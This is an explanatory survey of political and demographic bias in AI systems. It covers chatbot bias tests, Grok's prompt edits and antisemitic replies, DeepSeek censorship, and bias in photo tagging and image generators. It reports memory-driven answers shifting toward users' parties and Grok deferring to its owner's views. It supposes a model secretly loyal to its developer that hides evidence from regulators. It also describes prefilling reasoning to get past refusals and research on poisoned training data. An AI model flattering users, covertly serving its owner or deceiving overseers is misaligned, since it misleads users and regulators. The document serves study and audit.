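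OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the left-only shares for the other models: 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them.

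These results fit poorly with the idea that models share their creators' politics. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", both leaned left on American questions. One possible reason is that the models were trained on similar text, and The Decoder suggests that Grok may even have learned from other chatbots' outputs. Tuning may also contribute, since the example answers that developers use can lean left, as Ceron and colleagues found for OLMo 3.

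Grok's results were different in a test by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. When ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave biased answers, those answers leaned left, but Grok's mostly leaned right, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The Post used different questions and scoring, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither is enough to describe Grok's politics in general. xAI has also deliberately edited Grok's instructions, which makes it harder to compare versions.

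OpenAI told the Post that it couldn't replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, from the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment and removed its restrictions one at a time. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments, with the Post's figures in the first row.

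| Test conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No added instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No added instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Few Republicans would say yes, so a model that argues only against conquest isn't necessarily showing a left-wing bias. The last row includes only questions that divide the parties, where at least 30% of each side's voters support that side's answer.

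The Post also told models not to give "the essay" a title. The LessWrong post suggests that the word "essay" may have encouraged models to argue for one side, although the difference in its test was within the margin of error.

The 30-word limit clearly increased the number of one-sided answers, but it didn't make them unavoidable, since Gemini nearly always presented both sides within the same limit. The Post's test therefore shows a real difference in what the models leave out when space is short, but it overstates how one-sided ChatGPT is when it answers at normal length.

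### What each kind of test can show

Many earlier studies used political quizzes, which ask a model to agree or disagree with statements such as "The government should regulate corporations more." These studies generally found a left lean. Tam (2026) objects in *The Neutral Mask* that a quiz prevents a chatbot from saying there are good arguments on both sides, as it might otherwise do. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that when researchers gave two quizzes to seven chatbots, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer.

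A political quiz can show which side a model picks when it has to choose. This is useful if someone plans to have the model make decisions, such as which of two policy proposals to fund. But the quiz doesn't measure how slanted the model's ordinary explanations are.

Answers to open questions are closer to what users read, but counting the sides in an answer can miss a preference between them. In the LessWrong post, two AI models scored the answers again by stricter criteria. Without the fringe questions, GPT-5.5 had presented both sides in 81.1% of its answers, yet 72.6% of them showed at least some preference for the left. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share showing such a preference was 29.5%. The left lean was milder in open answers than in short ones, but it remained. The judges came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models they were scoring, but checks with a Google model and by hand mostly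 agreed with their scores.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested whether six models gave equally good help to both political sides, using 1,350 pairs of tasks such as writing an essay supporting each party's health policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without them, which may have affected the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the results, although GPT-5 gave broadly similar grades when Anthropic used it as a check.

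Such a test would catch a model that writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, but it could miss one that helps both sides equally well yet always recommends the same party's policy when someone asks what to do.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) combines several kinds of bias in one score. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the models' answers for faults such as giving personal opinions, covering one side more fully or echoing the user's angry language. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The remaining bias appeared mostly in replies to emotionally charged questions, and strongly liberal ones had the largest effect.

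OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure depends heavily on how often people discuss politics with ChatGPT. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones, and if one in 1,000 were, it would equal 10%. The estimate suggests that most users rarely encounter political bias, but it doesn't measure how slanted ChatGPT's political answers are.

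### Answers that depend on the user

In all these tests, the chatbot knows little or nothing about the person asking. Just before the November 2026 US midterm elections, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested ChatGPT in the accounts of 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked ChatGPT the same political questions four times in each account, twice with memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off.

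The researchers had to repeat each question because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. Two AI models rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favoring Democrats) to +3 (favoring Republicans), without being told whether memory was on. The researchers could then check whether answers with and without memory differed more in slant than answers without memory differed from each other.

CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found a small extra difference of 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized. These results are preliminary, and the researchers expect that the numbers may change.

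An average over all users could hide this kind of bias completely. If memory moves Democrats' answers slightly to the left and Republicans' answers equally far to the right, the two shifts cancel, and ChatGPT looks no more slanted than before. A company that tests only new accounts would also miss the bias. Such a small shift may or may not affect anyone's opinions.

The shift resembles sycophancy because the answers move toward what the user probably believes, but the study didn't look for a cause. ChatGPT may also have emphasized different facts because users' earlier conversations showed that they cared about different issues. Tailoring answers in this way is part of the purpose of memory.

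### What neutrality training changed inside Llama

To make political answers more balanced, Anthropic puts instructions in Claude's system prompt and rewards the model during training for answers that fit a list of traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as either liberal or conservative. A brief instruction may not achieve much by itself. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) had models judge rival national accounts of historical events and found that simple prompts against bias had a limited effect.

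Training can change the visible answers much more, but it may leave the model's internal associations in place. Tam examined this in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that comes in a base and a tuned version. Meta trained the tuned version on example answers and on preferences between answers, without reinforcement learning.

Tam first needed a direction that separates Democratic from Republican text. In earlier work, a probe had learned to tell the two parties apart from the tuned model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 of 32, it did this well. If the probe had to say which of two tweets, one from each party, was the Republican one, it would be right about 93.5% of the time. The partisan score of any text is

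s = h · w

where h is the list of activations and w is the probe's direction. Positive scores are on the Republican side and negative ones on the Democratic side.

Tam then gave both versions of the model the openings of 84 sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be". Some were about history, science or everyday matters, including how to cook a steak. The base model's scores ran from −0.500 to 1.253 and the tuned model's from −0.011 to 0.388, so the range shrank from 1.753 to about 0.4. The standard deviation fell from 0.235 to 0.07, so the change wasn't due only to a few extreme sentences.

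The text changed as well. Asked to continue a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, the base model wrote as if it were the foundation and praised free enterprise and limited government. The tuned model called it a conservative think tank and listed its positions. The base model didn't always lean the same way. It wrote that abortion access should be a right, but also that public health insurance for everyone would be a disaster.

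The narrower spread of scores doesn't necessarily show that the tuned model became politically neutral inside. Nearly all the scores were slightly positive, averaging 0.169, although the text wasn't right-leaning. Tam found that about two thirds of this average came from a constant that was the same for every sentence. A single feature, which responded to numbered points and formal citations, accounted for most of the part that came from the model's active features. Republicans happened to use that style more in the tweets, so the direction measures style as well as politics. The scores may have drawn together partly because the tuned model treats almost every question as a request for an orderly list.

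### Silent features and failed steering

To look for specific political content, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Its dictionary had 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active for any text. Tam read the tweets that most strongly activated the most partisan features and identified five features that concerned policy or political argument. One responded to attacks on Joe Biden and another to calls for progressive laws.

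In the tuned model, all five features were at zero for all 84 sentences, but they were only occasionally active in the base model too. There, the Biden feature was active for the sentence about the Heritage Foundation. Another feature, which Tam had linked to social justice, was active for six sentences, including ones about a healthy breakfast and buying a car, so its label may be too narrow. The overall change was still large, as the 84 sentences activated 706 different features in the base model and only 244 in the tuned one.

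Tam then steered both models by adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the activations. Given a sentence about diversity programs in the federal government, the base model called the programs "a joke" when pushed strongly along the Biden feature and a moral imperative when pushed along the progressive feature. The tuned model gave a balanced description both times. Both models responded to the steak sentence with ordinary cooking advice, whichever way Tam steered them.

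Adding αd to the activations always changes the partisan score by α(d · w), whatever the model does next. The score would therefore move equally in the two models even if Tam were wrong to take this as a sign that the tuned model's internal representation still responds to steering. The informative result is the difference in the models' text.

Tam concludes that alignment training cut the connection between partisan features and the model's output. That seems too strong, because in Tam's earlier work, pushing the same tuned model along the whole partisan direction made it reverse its stance and invent political authorities. The pushes along single policy features were also much weaker, with the strongest changing the partisan score by 1.46, compared with 12 for an equally long push along the whole direction. Tuning may therefore have made the model harder to steer without cutting the connection,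 much as it widened the margin that protects a true answer from social pressure.

In either case, neutrality training changes what the model writes by default but leaves the partisan direction in place. A model needs some knowledge of this kind to describe each party's views accurately, so it is debatable whether keeping it counts as bias. The practical risk is that something other than a researcher's edit will cause the direction to influence the model's answers. Tam suggests that a long conversation that reveals the user's politics might do this. The Princeton results fit that idea, but they concern ChatGPT, whose activations outsiders can't examine.

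The study covers one small model, and its probe was trained on the tuned version. Tam therefore warns that the base model's scores should be compared only for how widely they spread, not read as left or right. Training a second probe on the base model would show whether that model has its own partisan direction and how much tuning changed it.

### The US order on neutral AI

President Trump has signed an executive order under which language models bought by federal agencies must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" (quoted in Schaul). The order also calls for truthful answers, which neutrality does not guarantee. An answer can give both parties equal space and still get the candidates' positions wrong. In Forum AI's test, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

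Making a chatbot's answers more balanced does not always improve them. Gemini was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument for conquering territory, which made its answers more balanced but not obviously better. On some questions, such as whether the climate is warming, giving equal weight to both sides would make an answer less accurate.

The phrase "neutral, nonpartisan tools" doesn't specify which test a model has to pass. GPT-5.5 would look heavily biased if its answers were limited to 30 words, and much less biased without the limit. Tam's Llama would pass a test of its ordinary answers but might fail one that examined its activations. Buyers can usually test only the answers of closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

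Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". That claim is stronger than it needs to be, since people can agree that a model should help both parties equally well with the same task. But Buyl and colleagues have good reason to be wary of legal definitions, because a government that defines neutrality can define it in its own favor. They prefer rules that make developers disclose the choices that affect a model's politics.

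## Slant put in on purpose: Grok, Chinese censorship and how to tell intent from error

Since May 2025, xAI has published Grok's system prompt, which is one of the choices that affect the chatbot's politics. The company began doing this after an employee edited the prompt without permission to make Grok raise a political topic. Two more incidents followed that July. Company statements and the published prompts show much of what people did in these cases, whereas outsiders usually have to guess why a chatbot's answers changed.

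### "White genocide" in answers about baseball

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X, Elon Musk's social network, asked it about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has often accused politicians there of promoting such a genocide. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. A chatbot's answers normally vary, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" them.

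Late the next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". An employee, whom the company didn't name, had bypassed the usual review and changed the prompt at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. xAI restored the old prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

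Grok had also questioned whether six million Jews were killed in the Holocaust. xAI blamed the same edit, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the edit included a general instruction to doubt mainstream accounts, which Grok applied to a subject the employee may not have had in mind. By May 21, Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions on both subjects.

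In a similar case in February, an employee added an instruction that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed someone who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and xAI removed the instruction. But in tests that April, Grok still answered the same questions more mildly than before. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also using a less visible method, such as fine-tuning. That is possible, but a routine model update could have had the same effect.

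### The antisemitic replies of July

In June, Grok wrote that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised changes. On the weekend of July 4, xAI added instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, and to assume that media viewpoints are biased.

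On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted stereotypes about Jews in response to a user's surname. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the replies to the new instructions. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day, and Grok stopped giving text answers in public.

xAI gave a different explanation in its apology, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It said that a code update on the night of July 7 had accidentally restored a set of old instructions for 16 hours. It said it had tested which of them caused the replies, and it blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The others told it to reply like a human, keep the post engaging and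 reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Reflecting the tone of an antisemitic post meant adding to the abuse. xAI deleted the old code and rebuilt the system.

On either explanation, people had written instructions that encouraged Grok to offend, and the result went further than they wanted. xAI wanted the "politically incorrect" style, since it brought that instruction back on July 15, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Nothing suggests that xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, so the antisemitism was probably a side effect of the deliberate slant.

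### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinion

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. Two days later, Willison (2025), in *Grok*, described asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model's visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before it answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

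Willison found no hidden instruction to follow Musk. When asked, Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which called for sources representing all sides and didn't mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok combined the facts that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so based its own opinions on Musk's. When asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

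xAI confirmed the guess on July 15. The model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what Musk or the company had said. xAI added a line to the prompt that requires "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This was an output fix, and the company knew it. A comment in the prompt acknowledged that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports.

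### What the prompt edits changed

*The New York Times* measured the effect of xAI's edits by asking Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts the company had used on different dates. This helps separate the effect of the prompt from that of retraining the model. By July 11, the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had moved its answers to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025).

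Some answers reversed. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July 6 prompt, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents. A business version that ran without these prompts gave more neutral answers, so the prompts probably caused much of the slant in the public version.

Musk's statements connect some changes to a motive. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low birth rates, a favorite concern of Musk's (WUSF, 2025).

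The cause of more recent changes is harder to find. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. Scripted users revealed liberal or conservative views in small talk, then asked about abortion and pressed twice for a direct answer. The scores run from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). When Grok 3 took a position, it largely agreed with the user, scoring 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still gave conservatives conservative answers but scored only 3.9 to 4.7 with strongly liberal users.

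An average would hide most of this change, since the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72 when refusals count as 5. Timoneda also points out that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change or caused it by accident while training for something else.

Search results are another possible cause. In an October 2026 study by Convovo and a Cornell University professor, Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 US election races. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers also found extra instructions, invisible to users, in some of Grok's requests. Publishing a system prompt is therefore less useful if a company can add other text to it.

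Grok's slant can also reach people who never use the chatbot. xAI's model writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that other AI systems had cited about 356,000 times by March 2026. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its account of Ohio's 2019 abortion law with Wikipedia's. Wikipedia states neutrally that Governor Mike DeWine signed the law, while Grokipedia's version of the sentence begins by calling him "A longstanding pro-life advocate".

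### Censorship that the state requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that threatens state power or national unity. A Chinese developer may therefore deliberately censor a model to comply with the law, without agreeing with the censorship.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, shows that a model can censor information it still has. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 99 frequently censored topics. For nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more words relevant to the question than the answer did.

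*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers got a smaller version of R1 to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests by starting its reasoning with "I know that." Without that opening, the model often skipped its reasoning and refused. In a sample of 300 responses, 96% of refusals followed an empty reasoning section. But when the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, it refused only three, so the empty section was mostly a sign of censorship, not the cause.

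The amount of censorship varies even between models from one company. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor, and V3 refused 12.9% of them. The comparison favors V3 because the researchers chose prompts that R1 tended to censor, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of R1's censorship came from its own training.

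Rager and colleagues built a program that works like a web crawler to list the topics a model refuses to discuss. It makes the model begin its reply with a list of forbidden topics, then has the model write six requests about each new topic and checks whether it refuses at least half. Topics that pass this check become starting points for the next round. On Tulu 3, an open model whose safety training data are public, the program found about five in six of the topics the model had learned to refuse.

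The small version of R1 was Meta's Llama 3.3 with further training on DeepSeek's outputs. The original Llama discussed Taiwan, human rights and Chinese politics, but the DeepSeek version refused to, so DeepSeek's training had passed Chinese censorship on to an American model.

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove the censorship by retraining R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. The company named the result R1 1776 and tested it on more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the model as fully "uncensored" and reports no loss of ability in maths or reasoning.

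Rager and colleagues found that this was true only of the uncompressed model. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory it needs. The compressed R1 1776 refused 10 groups of topics that the uncompressed version discussed. Perplexity's paid service was running the compressed version, so its customers got a censored model that the company had advertised as uncensored. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025.

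The researchers didn't establish why compression brought the censorship back, but rounding offers a possible explanation. A simple form of compression replaces each weight w with

s × round(w / s)

where s is the size of the rounding step. Suppose that s is 0.01 and that retraining moved a weight from 0.412 to 0.414. Both values round to 0.41, so compression undoes the change. If retraining changed most weights by very little, many of them would return to the values they had in the censored model.

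### Telling error from manipulation

DeepSeek-R1 and Perplexity's compressed R1 1776 both refused to discuss Tiananmen Square. DeepSeek's refusal followed a government requirement, while Perplexity's was an accident, so no one can tell from the output alone whether the developer intended it. Rager and colleagues likewise say their crawler can find a refusal but not its source.

Bayes' rule shows why, and what sort of evidence would help:

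odds of intent after evidence = odds before × P(evidence if intended) / P(evidence if unintended)

Suppose one in ten slants of a certain kind is deliberate, so the odds of intent are 1 to 9. If a slanted answer is equally likely whether the slant is deliberate or accidental, seeing one leaves the odds unchanged. If investigators then find a written instruction that is 50 times more likely when someone intended the slant, the odds rise to 50 to 9, a probability of about 85%.

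Written records are usually the strongest evidence of intent. xAI publishes Grok's prompts, so anyone can see the date and wording of an edit, though these records don't cover training. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) used them to show how quickly the company changed Grok's instructions during one week in July 2025. A chatbot's own explanation is much weaker evidence. *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* reports that in May 2025 Grok told a user its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to discuss white genocide. That was partly right, but a model's explanation of its behavior can also be false.

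Public statements can show intent too, though a developer's politics aren't enough to prove it. US Vice President JD Vance says the people building AI will push their politics into every answer. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, objects that Musk is the one who has been caught doing it. The evidence against Musk goes beyond his politics, because he complained about particular answers and promised to change them.

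Asking who benefits from a slant helps decide where to look, but it can mislead. Musk might benefit from a chatbot that repeats his views, but Grok 4's searches for them were probably unintended. The Chinese government benefits when American chatbots praise it in Chinese, but their developers have no obvious wish to help it.

A slant that appears only under narrow conditions is another possible sign of intent, since someone may have aimed it at one person or event, but it can also arise by accident. Grok 4 searched for Musk's views on abortion but not on mangoes, and OpenAI's models mentioned goblins mostly in one personality. Both patterns were apparently unintended. The speed of a change may be better evidence. The goblin mentions spread over months of training, while Grok's "white genocide" remarks appeared within a day, which pointed to an edit.

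Hiding a change makes an innocent explanation less likely, especially when someone avoids a review, as the employee did in May. But companies also keep prompts secret for ordinary commercial reasons, and a deliberate slant may be public, as with China's rules. An audit can sometimes reveal a secret change. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a method for detecting ideological steering and a test of it on Grok 4's published prompt and a copy edited to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The method worked on these long prompts too, but detecting a change doesn't explain why someone made it.

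The developer's reaction helps distinguish intent from error mainly over time. Any company might apologize for an embarrassing answer and call it a mistake. It is harder to fake what the company later restores and whether it looks for the cause. The table applies these criteria to the cases above.

| Case | Evidence of intent | Possible beneficiary | Reaction | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
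| Grok on "white genocide" | A prompt edit that avoided review | People who promote the claim | xAI restored and published the prompt | One employee's deliberate act |
| Grok's antisemitic replies | Instructions that encouraged offence | None obvious | xAI deleted old instructions but restored a similar one | Deliberate slant with an unintended result |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk | None in the prompt | Musk | xAI added an instruction against it | Unintended |
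| DeepSeek-R1's refusals | Public legal requirements | Chinese government | Perplexity retrained the model | Deliberate, to satisfy the state |
| Compressed R1 1776 | None | Chinese government | Perplexity fixed its service | Unintended |

### Known biases and well-meant ones

Some cases fall between error and manipulation. Suppose the school learns that its essay-marking model takes half a point from village essays but keeps using it. Nobody put the bias there, so it is still inherited, but keeping it is now a choice. That choice is easy to defend if the school is paying for a replacement and correcting marks by hand in the meantime. If it keeps the model because lower marks for rural pupils save it scholarship money, the result is close to manipulation.

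A developer can also add a slant openly and for a good purpose. The school might announce that it will add half a point to every village essay to make up for poor rural libraries. Google's instruction to show more diverse people in generated images also had a benign aim. Both slants are deliberate, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the task justifies them. Openness lets the people affected object and helps users allow for the slant. Users can do this with Grok 4.20, which Musk promoted in February 2026 as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" on whether America is on stolen land, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'* (2026).

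### Concealed loyalty

A more serious worry is a model secretly loyal to its developer, or to one person who works there. It would serve its users normally almost all the time but favor that company or person when it mattered. It might give slightly worse advice about a competitor's product, or leave out damaging evidence when a regulator used it to review the company's documents. If the loyalty came from training, inspecting the prompt would not reveal it. A model that helped build its successor could also pass the loyalty on.

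Grok 4's searches for Musk's views show that a model can follow its owner's views without an instruction to do so, but they are not evidence that anyone deliberately built in loyalty to him. Users noticed the searches easily because they could read the search terms. A model that had learned Musk's opinions in training wouldn't have needed to search, so users would have had no search terms to read.

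Paired tests could catch some loyalties. A tester could give the model the same complaint twice, once about its developer and once about a rival, and compare the answers, as with the village and city essays. The comparison would miss a loyalty that appeared only in circumstances the tester hadn't thought of.

Checking the training data is another partial safeguard. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that harmful training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Adding good data does not reliably dilute the bad either. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November) found that clean data can make a deliberately poisoned set more effective in small models.

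Developers can make secret changes harder by requiring several people to approve each training run, recording who changed what, and letting outside examiners inspect the record and the model. xAI promised this kind of review for Grok's prompts after an employee bypassed the existing one. A review that covers only prompts would not stop someone from introducing the same slant through the training data.

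## Blocked labels, added instructions and internal edits: photo tagging, image generators and hiring

xAI could undo its employee's edit by restoring the old prompt. An inherited bias usually has no clean earlier version to restore, so companies often start with whatever they can change fastest. For Google Photos, that was a label.

### The missing gorillas in Google Photos

In May 2015, Google released its Photos app, which recognises what is in a picture so that users can search for "dog" or "sunset". A couple of months later, the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that it had labelled Black people as "gorillas", according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas* (2023). Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry" and was still working out how the mistake had happened, according to Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’*.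 A plausible cause is that the training photos included too few dark-skinned people, and nothing suggests that anyone intended the result.

A Google spokesperson later told WIRED that the company had blocked "gorilla" from searches and tags after the incident, and that it also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". The AI Incident Database reproduces WIRED's article.

PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that *The New York Times* tested Google Photos in May 2023 with 44 pictures of people, animals and objects. The app's search found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app couldn't find primates either. Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* says the block was still in place "nearly a decade later", but the newest report it lists is the 2023 article.

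Suppose a photo app gives every label a score and shows those above 0.5. A photo of a Black man scores 0.7 for "gorilla" and 0.6 for "person". If the developer blocks the "gorilla" label, the user sees only the correct label, "person", but the model still calculates 0.7 for "gorilla". Another feature that used the same scores to collect pictures of animals could include the photo.

The block reliably prevents one very offensive mistake, and a zoo visitor who can't find their gorilla photos is harmed much less than a person the app labels as a gorilla. But the block also hides whether Google has fixed the underlying error, because a search for gorillas would find nothing even if the model could now tell people from gorillas perfectly.

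### Why image generators drew so many white men

An image generator learns from captioned pictures. A prompt such as "a firefighter" doesn't specify the person's sex or race, so the model fills them in based on the training pictures captioned with that word. If most of those pictures show white men, most of the firefighters it generates will probably be white men too.

Safety filters can make the imbalance worse. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company filtered graphic and explicit pictures out of its image generator's training data. Models trained on the filtered data sometimes generated more men and fewer women than models trained on the original data. Perhaps the filter removed more pictures of women because web images sexualise women more often.

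In a hypothetical example, a collection contains 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, and a filter removes 200 of the women and 50 of the men. Women now make up 300 of the remaining 750 pictures, or 40%. If the developer counts each picture of a woman 1.5 times during training, the two groups balance again. OpenAI also reweighted its data in this way. Reweighting changes how the system is trained rather than correcting its outputs afterward, but it only undoes the effect of the filter, so any imbalance in the original pictures remains.

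In 2022, OpenAI added a second fix for prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. Since a share can't exceed 100%, at most about 8% of users said this before.

OpenAI didn't explain how this fix worked. According to NBC News' *No quick fix*, users suspected that it randomly added words such as "female" or "Asian" to their prompts. If so, a prompt for a "firefighter" might have become "Asian female firefighter", and the model would have drawn what the longer prompt described. It would still have associated the word "firefighter" with white men.

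### Gemini's Black Nazi soldiers

Google ran into the limits of this approach in February 2024, three weeks after its Gemini chatbot began generating images of people. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) describes how Gemini had produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people. Google paused the generation of all images of people.

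Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google wanted prompts for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people, because Gemini has users all over the world. But its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to create pictures of any group, but doesn't specify whether the tuning used hidden instructions, extra training or both.

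A rule that varies race whenever a prompt doesn't mention it could produce the historical errors. It would treat "a firefighter" and "a German soldier in 1943" the same way, because neither mentions race. The date and uniform make that variety inappropriate in the second picture, but recognising this takes some knowledge of history. Google meant to show more kinds of people, and the false history was a side effect.

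Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the responses had "shown bias" and promised structural changes and better testing before launches, according to Michigan Public (2024).

### Newer image models

Image generators still reproduce the old associations. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) generated 50 images for each of 30 professions with OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Meta's Emu and two models from Stability AI. All four showed strong gender skews, and none came closer than the others to an equal split. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) found systematic gender and ethnicity biases in five models, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.1.

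An equal split is a debatable standard, since many professions don't have one. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) instead compared 8,000 images from four generations of Stable Diffusion with US workforce figures. Men appeared in 76.4% of the images, and even in 57.6% of those for historically female occupations. On average, women's share of the images was 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the workforce, so the models exaggerated real differences as well as reproducing them. Bias didn't fall steadily from one generation to the next, and the widely used SDXL was more skewed than the older SD 1.5. In a preliminary comparison, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 seemed less biased for four of five occupations.

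Google's Nano Banana Pro shows a similar problem with race. In December 2025, The Guardian's *Google’s AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised ‘white saviour’ visuals* described the results of entering the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa" tens of times. All but two of the pictures showed a white woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts behind them. Some also included the logos of large charities, though the prompt didn't mention them.

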